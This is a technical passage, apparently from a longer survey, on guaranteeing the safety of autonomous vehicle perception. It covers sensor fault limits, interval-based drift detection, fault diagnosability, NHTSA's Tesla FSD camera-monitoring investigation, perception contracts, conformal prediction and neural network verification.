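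Marzullo asks for sensors that fail independently and warns that they may be hard to construct. The proof requires only a correct fault limit, but independence is the usual reason for believing that the limit is correct. If each of three sensors is wrong in one step out of 1,000, independently of the others, then two or more are wrong in about three steps per million, or roughly one step every nine hours at ten steps a second. If a shared cause also makes two sensors wrong in one step out of 10,000, the rate rises to nearly four steps an hour.

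Even the rate that assumes independent failures is high for a safety claim. In this example, shared causes contribute to only a tenth of each affected sensor's failures, yet they raise the rate of double failures more than thirtyfold.

Adding sensors of the same kind helps little when a single condition, such as fog, can make them all wrong together. Suppose a car has three lidars and a radar, with a fault limit of one. If fog makes all three lidars report the same false distance, the rule keeps what those three allow and ignores the radar. Covering fog would take a fault limit of three, and the car would then keep everything that any one sensor allows. The three lidars do protect against faults that affect only one of them, such as a loose bracket.

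Different kinds of sensor can also share weak points. The same neural network may process both lidar and camera readings, or software may convert both using the same wrong calibration. Vehicles that share data about a pedestrian must place that pedestrian on a common map, so an error in the map can shift all their sets together.

A designer can account for known shared causes without raising the fault limit for every combination of sensors. The proof for the secure estimator requires only that at least one of the groups the estimator checks contains no wrong sensor, so the groups can differ in size. The designer can list the combinations of sensors that a single cause could make wrong and, for each one, intersect the sets of the remaining sensors. The union of these intersections contains the true state as long as the actual fault is on the list.

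For the example car, the list might contain each sensor alone, plus the lidar and the camera together. The last entry adds the radar as a group of its own. With the late clock, the estimate becomes two ranges, 47.98 to 48.8 m and 48.9 to 49.02 m, which together include the true gap. When all the sensors work, the estimate is 47.98 to 48.8 m, the same as with a fault limit of one, so the extra protection does not widen the estimate in this step. A general fault limit of two would have kept the whole prediction.

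If the motion model is wrong, every method that works inside the predicted set loses the true state. The stopped vehicle might roll backwards and close the gap faster than the model allows. In a train-control example, Marzullo treats the position predicted from the train's commands as one more sensor. The example car could do the same and keep only the gap values that at least three of its four sources allow. It would then tolerate one wrong source, including the prediction. But the prediction comes from earlier readings, so a sensor fault that has already corrupted the set can make both the prediction and the sensor wrong.

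## Detecting faults and drift that break the bounds

A fault limit lets the example car tolerate a wrong sensor without noticing it. But one unnoticed fault uses up the whole limit, and a second can then remove the true gap from the set. The software therefore also has to detect when a sensor has exceeded its bound, and it can use the sets it already computes as a simple test.

If every sensor's error is within its bound, every sensor's interval contains the true gap. So if the intervals have no point in common, at least one bound has been broken. Suppose the lidar puts the gap between 49.2 and 49.6 m and the radar puts it between 48.0 and 49.0 m. These intervals don't overlap, so at least one of the two sensors is off by more than its bound. If the bounds are right for working sensors, this check never raises a false alarm, whereas most statistical tests accept some rate of false alarms.

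The test also works with a motion model, though an empty set can then also mean that the model or the starting set is wrong. Outer approximations can make the software miss an alarm but can't cause a false one, because if two enlarged sets don't meet, the exact sets inside them don't either. Rounding can cause a false alarm, though only when the margin is as small as a rounding error. *ZETA* (Rego, Scott and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for zonotope calculations whose interval arithmetic omits outward rounding to save time, so two sets that only just touch could appear separate.

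A point common to all the sensors' bounds doesn't prove that the sensors are correct. They may all be wrong in the same direction, or one may have an error too small to detect, like the lidar with the 0.25 m drift described earlier.

### A slow drift in the lidar

Suppose the example car's lidar begins to read too far, by a bias that grows by 0.02 m a minute. Its ordinary error of up to 0.2 m comes on top. Over an hour or so the car comes up behind many vehicles, and each time the software compares the lidar and radar readings at a single instant. With a bias b and ordinary errors e₁ and e₂, the readings are

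lidar = gap + b + e₁  and  radar = gap + e₂

The lidar's interval extends 0.2 m to either side of its reading, so it misses the true gap when b + e₁ is more than 0.2 m. A bias above 0.4 m always causes a miss, because the ordinary error can offset at most 0.2 m of it. A smaller bias may also cause one, and any bias does when the ordinary error is +0.2 m.

The alarm goes off when the two readings differ by more than 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 m. In the worst case, the lidar's ordinary error is −0.2 m and the radar's is +0.5 m, which together cancel 0.7 m of the bias. The alarm is therefore certain to detect the bias only if it exceeds 1.4 m.

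At 0.02 m a minute, the bias takes 70 minutes to reach 1.4 m, and the enclosure can be wrong without an alarm for all that time, though usually for less. If both ordinary errors stay near zero, the enclosure becomes wrong at 10 minutes and the alarm goes off at 35 minutes.

If the radar is right, its 1 m wide interval contains the true gap. The computed interval always lies inside the radar's, so the planner can overestimate the smallest possible gap by at most 1 m. The planner could keep an extra metre of distance to allow for this, but using the radar alone would work at least as well.

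Comparing the lidar with its own earlier readings is a good way to catch jumps but hardly helps with slow drift. In one second the lidar drifts by a third of a millimetre, while uncertainty about speed widens the range of predicted gaps by 0.4 m. The prediction also starts from a set that the drift has already shifted.

Averaging works better but requires another assumption. Suppose at most 0.3 m of the combined 0.7 m error can persist, about half of it from the lidar's clock offset, and the rest averages out over a minute. The software can then raise an alarm when the average difference exceeds 0.3 m, and a bias above 0.6 m will always trigger it. But the error bounds alone don't guarantee that any of the error averages out, and if it doesn't, the alarm may be false.

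Comparing against a more accurate source also shortens the delay. For two sources with error bounds σ₁ and σ₂, a bias in one is certain to cause an alarm once it exceeds 2(σ₁ + σ₂). The table applies this to the drifting lidar. For the comparison with the map, the example assumes the car knows its distance from a wall to within 0.05 m, including any error in its own position.

| Lidar compared with | Combined bounds | Detection certain above | Time to reach that bias |
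|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 0.7 m | 1.4 m | 70 min |
| A second lidar | 0.4 m | 0.8 m | 40 min |
| Radar, averaged over a minute | 0.3 m | 0.6 m | 30 min |
| A mapped wall, at 15 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 25 min |
| A mapped wall, car stopped | 0.08 m | 0.16 m | 8 min |

The last row is much better because the timestamp error disappears when the car stands still, which leaves a lidar bound of 0.03 m. The car benefits only if it stops in front of a suitable wall often enough. A second lidar doesn't reveal drift if heat makes both lidars drift alike. The car's existing third sensor, the stereo camera, doesn't speed up detection, because its interval and the lidar's are guaranteed not to overlap only when the bias exceeds 3.4 m.

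### Detectable and isolable faults

In the terms of fault diagnosis, 1.4 m is the **minimum detectable fault** for a bias in the lidar when only the radar checks it. Zhang, Puig and Ifqir (2024), in *Robust LPV Fault Diagnosis Using the Set-Based Approach for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, show how to compute such figures for a moving vehicle. Their method uses the residual, the difference between a sensor's reading and the value that the observer expects. In a healthy vehicle the residual settles into some set R. A constant fault of size f moves it into another set, R(f), and the minimum detectable fault is the smallest f for which

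R ∩ R(f) = ∅

For the lidar and radar, the residual is the difference between their readings. It lies between −0.7 and 0.7 m when both sensors work, and between b − 0.7 and b + 0.7 m when the lidar has a bias b. The two ranges do not overlap if b exceeds 1.4 m.

Identifying which sensor has failed is harder. The **minimum isolable fault** is the smallest fault whose residuals can't be confused with those of any other fault. A lidar that reads 2 m too far and a radar that reads 2 m too near produce the same difference, so with only these two sensors, no lidar bias is isolable, however large. The stereo camera can show which of the two is wrong, but is certain to do so only if the bias exceeds 3.4 m. If the car had a second lidar instead, a bias of 0.8 m in the first would be enough to show that one of the lidars was wrong, and 1.4 m would show which one.

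Zhang and colleagues tested their method on data from a prototype vehicle that drove round a 3.5 km test track at Versailles-Satory in France. An observer based on zonotopes tracked the vehicle's sideslip and yaw rate (how fast it turns). The researchers then added artificial faults to the steering and the sensors. The observer detected sudden faults immediately and drifts after a delay that depended on how steeply they grew.

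Some faults had to be larger for the software to isolate them than to detect them. It could distinguish a steering fault from a yaw-rate sensor fault only when the steering fault was about 60% larger than the smallest it could detect. Other pairs of faults shifted the residual in different directions, so the software could separate them as soon as it could detect them.

The theory covers constant faults once the residual has settled, and the tests covered a handful of injected faults on one track. Still, a designer can use the approach to find, before the car drives, how large a fault may go unnoticed. The envelope could include this size alongside the error bounds.

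### Finding the faulty module

A car's perception system contains many modules besides the sensors, such as object detectors and the software that fuses their results. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) analyzes faults in the system with a theory from computer engineering about how many faulty processors can be identified when processors test one another. In this theory, a working processor tests the others correctly, and a faulty one may return any result.

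If at most t of n processors are faulty, the results always identify the faulty ones if and only if three conditions hold:

- n is at least 2t + 1, so the working processors are in the majority.
- At least t others test each processor.
- For every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p processors tests more than p processors outside the group.

Suppose five processors form a ring, and each tests only the next one. The first condition would allow two faults, but the second allows only one. If processor 1 is faulty, its test of processor 2 is unreliable, and no other processor tests processor 2. The results therefore can't show whether processor 2 is also faulty.

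Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, extended this to self-driving software, where a typical test compares the obstacles that two modules report. The number of faults such tests can identify depends heavily on how reliable the tests are. The researchers considered three models of test reliability. In all three, a test passes if every output it compares is correct. In the strictest model, it fails if any output is wrong. In the middle one, it fails if only some outputs are wrong but may pass if all of them are, because two detectors with similar training can make the same mistake. In the weakest, it may pass whenever any output is wrong. For the system they studied, the tests could identify up to five simultaneous faults under the strictest model, three under the middle one and none under the weakest.

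The interval test fits the weakest model exactly, since an alarm indicates a real fault but a pass does not rule one out. The test therefore cannot guarantee identifying the faulty sensor when the drift is small. Once a fault is large enough that every comparison with a working sensor must fail, the middle model applies and restores the guarantee. The example car's lidar, radar and camera satisfy the three conditions for one fault, but a lidar bias must exceed 3.4 m before both of its comparisons are certain to fail.

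Antonante and colleagues compared several ways of inferring the faults from the test results. The deterministic method looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain every failed test. The probabilistic method, a factor graph, learns from training data how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm, then looks for the most likely set of faults. The learned methods are graph neural networks trained to label each possible fault directly. Of the two simple baselines, one marks everything involved in a failed test as faulty, and the other marks whichever module the designer ranked as less reliable.

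The trials ran Apollo, an open-source self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in a driving simulator. Eighteen tests compared the outputs of the lidar, camera and radar detectors and the fusion software to find missed or false obstacles, wrong positions and wrong labels. The ten scenarios included an overturned truck, a hidden pedestrian and two turkeys. The table gives the accuracy for identifying individual faults and for the easier task of detecting whether any fault was present.

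| Method | Identification | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Best neural network (GraphSAGE) | 92.8% | 76.7% |
| Blame the lower-ranked module | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Deterministic | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything involved | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The factor graph scored highest at identification, but only slightly above a rule that needs no training, and it did worse at detection because it sometimes dismissed a failed test as a false alarm. The 93.3% figure also overstates how well it finds faults, because it counts faults correctly labelled as absent. About 85% of the faults it reported were real, and it found only about 67% of the real ones.

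The researchers also derive a limit on the average number of future mistakes, which assumes independent samples from the same conditions. Their samples were 0.3 s apart within the same few scenarios, so they were far from independent. The position test also allowed differences of up to 2.5 m, which the lidar drift in the example would take about two hours to reach.

The monitor did give useful warning of large failures, though. In a scenario not included in its training data, a deer crossed the road and the camera missed it. The radar detected the deer, and the disagreement raised an alarm 7.19 s before the collision. At 8.43 m/s, the car needed only about 1.4 s to stop. The alarm then stopped for a few metres because the deer had left the radar's field of view and the lidar and camera both missed it, so there was no disagreement and the test passed. Over ten more runs at different times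 of day and in different weather, the first alarm came 7.54 s before the collision on average, and there were no false alarms.

### Diagnosis without a spare sensor

All these comparisons need at least two sources of the same information, which aren't always available. In June 2025, the Japanese lunar lander Resilience hit the Moon hard after its laser range finder began to give wrong altitudes in the last few kilometres. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) cites this case and proposes a method that relies on a model of the perception system instead of extra sensors.

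The software runs simple reliability tests, such as counting the distinctive points in a camera image. It predicts the test results for each possible fault and compares these predictions with the actual results. It can also choose a movement that would make the predictions differ from one another as much as possible, as long as this doesn't take the robot too far off course.

A car could use the same idea. Suppose its lidar reads 0.6 m too far at 15 m/s. The cause could be a constant bias or a clock error of 40 ms. If the car slows to 7.5 m/s, a clock error would add only 0.3 m, while a constant bias would still add 0.6 m. The car would need a better reference than its radar to see the difference, though. Han and colleagues demonstrated their method on a space robot that turned to get a more informative view, and they assume only one fault is present at a time. The ZETA library includes active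 fault diagnosis for linear systems, using sets instead of probabilities.

Other recent monitors learn to detect when perception is unreliable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that learns rules people can read and check, but reports that the monitor's accuracy is often below 100%. Unlike the interval test, such a monitor can raise a false alarm even when every bound is correct. According to *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026), the robotaxi company Zoox has introduced a "robot monitor" meant to track the vehicle's overall health and coordinate its redundant subsystems.

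### Restoring the guarantee after an alarm

An alarm shows that an assumption has failed, but it doesn't repair the set. Antonante and colleagues leave the response to future work, and Zhang and colleagues plan to extend their method to cover control after a fault. According to the basic theory, a repair must give the car a set that contains the true state now and assumptions that hold from now on.

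Dropping the faulty sensor only works if the software has identified the right one, which the interval test may not be able to do. Even if the software correctly identifies the lidar, dropping it stops new errors but leaves the old ones in the set.

So the software also has to restart from a larger set, built without using the old one. In the example at the start of this section, the lidar reading is 49.2 to 49.6 m and the radar reading is 48.0 to 49.0 m. If the lidar is known to be at fault, the radar's interval is a sound new starting set for the gap. The software also has to rebuild the speed range, for example from the wheel sensors, because earlier lidar readings may have narrowed it wrongly. If the faulty sensor is unknown, the software can keep both intervals, as the relaxed intersection does. The true gap is then in one of them as long as at least one sensor is right, and the planner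 brakes for the shortest possible gap, 48.0 m.

A designer can avoid the restart by having the software compute, from the beginning, a second set that never uses the lidar. This set is wider, but lidar faults cannot affect it, so the software can switch to it at once. To cover a fault in any one sensor, the car needs one such set per sensor.

The third option is to keep the lidar and widen its bound to cover its current error and any further drift. If the radar is right, these readings put the lidar's error between 0.4 and 1.4 m. A bound of 1.4 m is therefore safe for now, but it allows gaps from 48.0 to 50.8 m. That range includes the radar's whole interval, so the lidar no longer helps narrow the estimate.

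The lidar becomes useful again only with fresh evidence. If the car stops in front of the mapped wall, it can measure the lidar's bias to within 0.08 m and subtract it. At 15 m/s the lidar's bound is then 0.28 m, plus 0.02 m for every minute since the stop. This bound holds only if the drift does not speed up, which is a new assumption that needs justifying. Agreement with the radar is not enough to readmit the lidar, because the two can still agree when the lidar has drifted by up to 1.4 m.

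If the fault limit is one and the lidar has failed, the radar and camera must both be correct. The vehicle's fallback plan should specify what the vehicle does in that condition and when it stops.

### The investigation of Tesla's camera monitoring

The Tesla investigation by the US regulator, NHTSA, concerns a monitor that should warn the driver when the cameras can't see well enough. The driving system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, requires a human driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA classes it as partial automation.

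NHTSA opened the current stage, engineering analysis EA26002, on 18 March 2026. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the preliminary evaluation that began in October 2024. The analysis includes Model S and X cars from 2016 onwards, Model 3 from 2017, Model Y from 2020 and Cybertrucks from 2023, all equipped with FSD. Besides the nine crashes mentioned earlier, which caused one death and one injury, NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related.

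Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced the degradation detection system as it moved to cameras alone. NHTSA says the missing and late alerts in glare and airborne dust raise concerns about both the original system and a later update. When it reviewed Tesla's responses, NHTSA also found further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle in its path or never detected it.

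Without radar or lidar, the car has no other kind of sensor to check the cameras against. The software has to judge whether the images are reliable largely from the images themselves, and glare or fog can affect several cameras at once. The deer scenario shows how radar can detect an object that a camera misses. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the cameras' limitations.

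In the letter, NHTSA also asks for figures that an operating envelope would need, including the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view and to alert the driver. The agency asks whether changes meant to reduce false braking made the system miss more real hazards. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

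Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and doesn't make the vehicle autonomous. According to NHTSA, Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Tesla also described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes some crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

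Some of Tesla's public statements go further than the footnote. In the letter, NHTSA lists fifteen examples, including a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. Most of the answers on detection distances and alert times were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight other questions, including those on the individual crashes, the driver alerts and the changes to reduce false braking.

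## Bounding the errors of neural perception

An engineer can bound a lidar's error by adding up known effects, such as those of a clock offset or a bent bracket, because the reading depends on a few quantities through simple formulas. This method doesn't work for a neural network that estimates distance from a camera image, because the network computes the distance from hundreds of thousands of pixel values using parameters set by training. Nobody can tell from those parameters how far off the estimate will be when low sun hits a wet windscreen.

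The error can also change sharply with conditions. TaxiNet, a network from Boeing, estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from a camera picture. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) sorted headings into three classes. TaxiNet chose the right class for 91.25% of bright pictures but only 53.87% of dark ones, so a single accuracy figure on a data sheet could not describe both.

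Suppose the example car replaces its stereo software with a network that estimates the gap from one camera image. The car needs a bound on the network's error before it can use this estimate in a set. Engineers can sample the network's errors and prove that the controller tolerates errors of that size, calibrate a statistical bound on separate data, or analyse the network's arithmetic directly. These methods bound the error in a distance that the network outputs, so they don't cover an obstacle that it fails to detect.

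### Perception contracts

A perception contract states, for each true state, the set of outputs that the perception system may produce. Write h(x, e) for the output in state x and environment e, where e covers things like fog and light, and M(x) for the permitted set. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two conditions over a stated range of states and environments:

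- **Conformance:** h(x, e) lies in M(x) for every state x and environment e in the range.
- **Correctness:** the vehicle stays safe if its controller receives any value in M(x) in place of the real output.

If both hold, the vehicle is safe with the real network, because every real output is one that the correctness proof allowed for.

Suppose the contract requires the network's reported gap to be within 5% of the true gap. The example car brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 22.5 m to stop from 15 m/s, and its controller brakes once the reported gap is below 26 m. While the network reports 26 m or more, the true gap is at least 26/1.05, or about 24.8 m. The car covers another 1.5 m before the next frame, so it starts braking with at least 23.3 m left, which is enough. If the contract allowed errors of 15%, the car might start braking with only 21.1 m left, which is too late. A wider contract is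 easier for the network to meet, but it may make it impossible to prove that the car is safe.

Engineers can prove correctness because they know the controller's code and have equations for the vehicle's motion. They compute every state the vehicle could reach if the network gave any permitted output, and check that all of these states are safe. Researchers instead test conformance on samples, because nobody has written down how the network's output depends on the environment.

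### Two landing tests

Li and colleagues applied this to a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. The landing approach starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. To be safe, the aircraft has to stay inside a series of progressively smaller boxes as it descends.

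The contract's sets are balls, and regression on the samples gives a centre for each state and a radius large enough to cover a chosen share of the errors. The software then computes the states that the aircraft could reach. If some lie outside the boxes, it splits the set of starting positions, drops the lighting conditions in which perception did worst, and fits a new contract. After 12 rounds, it had a set of lighting conditions in which it could prove correctness.

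Besides dark conditions, the envelope excluded some with near-normal light, because glare at certain sun angles hid the runway points. The same angles helped in dimmer light. An engineer writing an envelope by hand would probably have set a minimum light level and missed the glare problem.

The researchers wanted at least 90% conformance. For a fixed contract and n independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality says that, with confidence 1 − δ, the true rate p and the sampled rate p̂ satisfy

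p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

A margin of 1% at 99.9% confidence requires about 34,500 samples. The study used 40,000, of which 92.4% conformed to the contract. Strictly, the inequality doesn't apply, because the software had fitted the contract to those same samples. But in a fresh test of 30 simulated landings under the permitted lighting, 98.6% of about 30,000 outputs conformed, and every landing was safe.

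A rate of 98.6% still leaves an average of about 14 violations per landing, and the proof assumes there are none. One of the 30 aircraft left the computed set of reachable states, though it stayed within the safety boxes. So the safe landings are good evidence about the system, but the proof doesn't fully explain them. Under the excluded lighting, 8 of 10 simulated landings were unsafe, which suggests the software had found a real limit.

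In a second study, a simulated drone flew through gates in fog and poor light. The researchers settled for a conformance target of 70% because the perception system was so sensitive. All 20 test flights within the permitted conditions were safe, but only one in 20 was safe outside them.

A vehicle can't look up M(x) while moving, because it doesn't know its true state x. It needs the contract in reverse, which maps an output to a set of true values that could have produced it. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a small network to produce such sets for a real quadcopter. The drone's camera software estimated the position of a landing pad from a printed marker, and the network turned each estimate into an ellipsoid that should contain the pad. Training penalised ellipsoids that missed the pad or were too large.

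The drone landed only when the ellipsoid fitted inside a target box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high. Otherwise, it moved closer and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 trials, while a version that relied on the first estimate failed in 9.

Sun and colleagues also tested the effect of a sensor changing after training. Most of the position error came from a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the drone. When they lengthened the delay in four steps without retraining the network, the share of ellipsoids that missed the pad rose from 0.19% to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and 11.05%. (The 0.19% is puzzling, because the paper describes about 300 measurements per setting, and one miss in 300 would be 0.33%.) The camera's images were as sharp as before, so a check on image quality would not have detected the change.

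### Cruise control in rain and fog

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) used a reversed contract to correct a car's perception as it drives. In a simulator, a car followed another vehicle while keeping to its lane. One network detected the vehicle ahead and another detected the lane. With a depth camera, they gave the distance to the vehicle, the car's heading and its offset from the lane centre.

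For each output y, the software works out the set of states that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

It then picks the riskiest state in this set, such as the one closest to the vehicle ahead or to the edge of the lane, and the controller acts as if the car were in that state. The car stays safe if the set contains the true state and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

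The researchers learned the sets from 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs, collected during three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. They used a Bayesian neural network, whose parameters are random, so repeated runs on the same output give a spread of possible states. On data held out from training, 91.2% of the sets contained the true state.

The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the ordinary networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe. In the other 45, which had rain or fog, the car collided or left its lane. The correction kept the nine clear-weather scenarios safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe. Journeys in those 33 took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

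Miao and colleagues link the 12 remaining failures to non-conformance, because the logs of those drives include moments when the set did not contain the true state. That fits the theorem, which rules out failures as long as its assumptions hold. But about 9% of the sets in the separate test also missed the true state, so many of the successful drives probably had misses too.

The choice of controller made a large difference, as the results for the 45 scenarios show.

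| Steering method | Unsafe scenarios made safe |
|---|---|
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 of 15 |
| Modified Stanley controller | 12 of 15 |
| Modified Pure Pursuit | 6 of 15 |

All three controllers used the same networks and learned contract, on the same roads and in the same weather. Some controllers therefore either tolerated misses better or kept the car in states where misses were rarer. A conformance rate measured with one controller is weak evidence of how safe the car would be with another.

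### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces "the error never exceeds this bound" with "the error exceeds this bound in at most a stated share of cases". The split version needs a trained network and a separate set of calibration images with known true distances. The engineer computes the network's error on each calibration image and sorts the errors by size. With n errors and a permitted miss rate α, the bound is the error in position

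k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 errors and a miss rate of 1%, k is 1,000 × 0.99, so the bound is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 m and the network reports a gap of 41.0 m, the interval is 39.2 to 42.8 m.

The reasoning is the same as for models fitted to recorded runs. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, its error is among the ten largest of the 1,000 with probability 1%, and it can exceed the bound only in that case. The method works for any network and any distribution of errors, but a 1% miss rate requires at least 99 calibration errors. With fewer, k is larger than n and the method gives no finite bound.

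The 1% is an average over both possible calibration sets and driving conditions. If the errors are independent, about nine in ten calibration sets of 999 images give a true miss rate between 0.5% and 1.6%. To see the effect of driving conditions, suppose the car drives in daylight 90% of the time, with a miss rate of 0.2%, and at dusk the other 10%, with a miss rate of 8.2%. The average is exactly 1%, but at dusk the network's error exceeds its bound nearly once a second.

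At ten frames a second, a miss rate of 1% means one miss every ten seconds on average. But misses tend to cluster because successive frames look alike. The 360 misses this rate allows in an hour could all occur in one 36-second stretch, such as when the car drives past a low sun.

A failed sensor breaks the exchangeability assumption. If all the calibration images came through a clean lens, images taken through ice are not random draws from the same source, and their errors may all exceed the bound. Adding images from failed sensors to the calibration set doesn't fully solve this. If 0.5% of the calibration images come from dirty lenses, the bound can be too small for every one of them and still meet the 1% target. The engineer would need a separate bound for dirty lenses and a reliable way to tell when to use it.

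### Bounds for whole drives and different conditions

A set-based estimator needs an error bound that holds for a whole run, because a single error outside the bound can corrupt all the later sets. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore calibrates on complete runs, using the largest error in each run as a single data point. Frames within a run may be related in any way, but the runs must be independent and come from the same conditions. With 999 runs, the 990th smallest of these largest errors bounds the error in every frame of a new run with a probability of at least 99%.

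A single error bound for the whole run has to cover the most difficult moment, so it is looser than necessary at easier ones. In their December 2025 paper, Geng and colleagues reduce this excess by dividing the possible states into regions and giving each one its own bound. This helps because a network may, for example, be accurate on straights but poor near corners. Each region i has a permitted failure rate αᵢ, and these rates add up to the overall rate α, so the chance that at least one regional bound fails during a run is at most α. A search program chooses region boundaries and failure rates that should keep the computed sets small.

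They tested this on two simulated systems, with a target of 95% of runs. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and a network estimates its position from an image. The other was a one-tenth-scale racing car that used lidar to take a corner. They compared their method with an existing one whose bounds vary with time instead of state. The table shows the version of each method that gave the smallest sets.

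| Test | Bounds vary with | Total size of the sets | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | State (7 regions) | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | Time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | State (9 regions) | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | Time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

The sets were 21% smaller for Mountain Car but only 0.5% smaller for the racing car. However, the researchers could prove a larger safety margin for the racing car, 21 cm from the walls instead of 20 cm. The analysis takes place before the vehicle drives, so the long computing times are less of a problem.

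The Mountain Car images were blurred, although the network had trained only on sharp ones. The guarantee still held because the calibration runs contained the same blur. Conformal prediction can therefore bound a network's errors in conditions it was not trained on, but the guarantee does not apply when a vehicle operates outside the conditions used for calibration.

Watson and colleagues also separate conditions, but they compute the probability of an accident instead of an error bound. For each lighting condition, they count how often TaxiNet gives each output in each true state. They combine these frequencies with a model of the aircraft and its controller to build a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. They then use the chain to calculate the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from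 it.

If the vehicle had at least a 90% probability of starting on the centreline and well aligned, its worst-case chance of failure over 40 steps was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. Pooling the bright and dark images gave 30.7%, which is about ten times too high for bright light and little more than half the figure for the dark.

The method can also put an upper bound on the risk when nobody knows how the light will change. If the probability of an error in each stretch of 20 steps is at most ε, whatever the lighting, then the probability of an error across k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For TaxiNet, ε was 30.6%, so the bound reaches 84% after only five stretches. Watson and colleagues caution that their models are simplified and that the absolute numbers should be treated with some scepticism. The model also draws errors independently at each step, while a real network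 may repeat the same error while the view stays the same.

### Verifying the network directly

A neural network mostly computes weighted sums and simple functions such as max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Given the range of every input, software can compute the range of each sum and function in turn, up to the output. This is the same idea as moving a set through a motion model, and the ranges can become too wide in the same way.

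Suppose an input p lies between −1 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, p), another computes max(0, −p), and the output is their sum. Each neuron's value is between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic gives an output range of 0 to 2. The real range is 0 to 1, because the two neurons are never positive together. Exact methods treat positive and negative inputs to each neuron as separate cases, so the number of cases can double with each neuron, and a hundred neurons could give 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Practical tools therefore start with loose ranges and split cases only where those ranges are too loose.

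The engineer also has to describe the disturbance. For noise, each pixel may vary by a small amount independently of the others. Fog changes all the pixels together. A simple model mixes a clear image with grey:

foggy image = (1 − t) × clear image + t × grey

Here t is the fog's density, from 0 to 1. If the software lets every pixel vary separately, it also has to cover many images that no fog could produce. Putting this formula in front of the network as an extra layer is better, because t is then the only unknown input.

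*veriFIRE* (2026) verifies a wildfire detector under blur. The manufacturer's blur formula contains operations that verification tools handle badly, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the formula and placed that network in front of the detector. The combined network has four inputs: two for the target's position, one for the amount of blur and one for the target's brightness. The proof covers the imitated blur rather than the manufacturer's formula. The researchers argue that the difference between the two is negligible compared with the sensor's noise, but a strict guarantee would need a proved limit on that difference.

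A rough road or a loose bracket could move the camera. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report on a yearly contest between verification tools, cites three papers on protecting perception networks against such motion.

The size of the network limits this approach. Watson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that verification generally works only for networks of modest size, and in 2023 Li and colleagues considered their landing and drone systems well beyond the available tools. In the Mountain Car study, Geng and colleagues computed sets directly through the controller, a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, but used a statistical bound for the perception network, whose input is an image of 240,000 pixels. Checking a single image is much easier than what they did, though, because their sets had to cover 90 steps of driving.

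Such a check also covers only the images someone chooses. Suppose a tool proves that, for one photograph taken 40 m from a parked van, the network's distance estimate stays between 39.1 and 41.2 m in any fog up to a stated density. This bounds the error at 1.2 m for that photograph, but it doesn't cover the view from 39 m or a van of another colour. To cover every state in the envelope, the engineer needs a model of all the images the camera could produce there. Li and colleagues describe earlier work that used the camera's geometry to build such a model for aircraft landing. That approach gave strong guarantees, but it took expert work and suited only that application.

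### Putting the bound into the estimator

Once the network has an error bound, an estimator can treat it like any other sensor. Niknejad, Sankar and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers*, give the network's output the same form as a lidar reading, y = Cx + v, with v in a stated set V. They represent V as a constrained zonotope. It doesn't have to be centred on zero, so it can include a constant bias. With a set-propagation observer, the difference e between the true and estimated states changes according to

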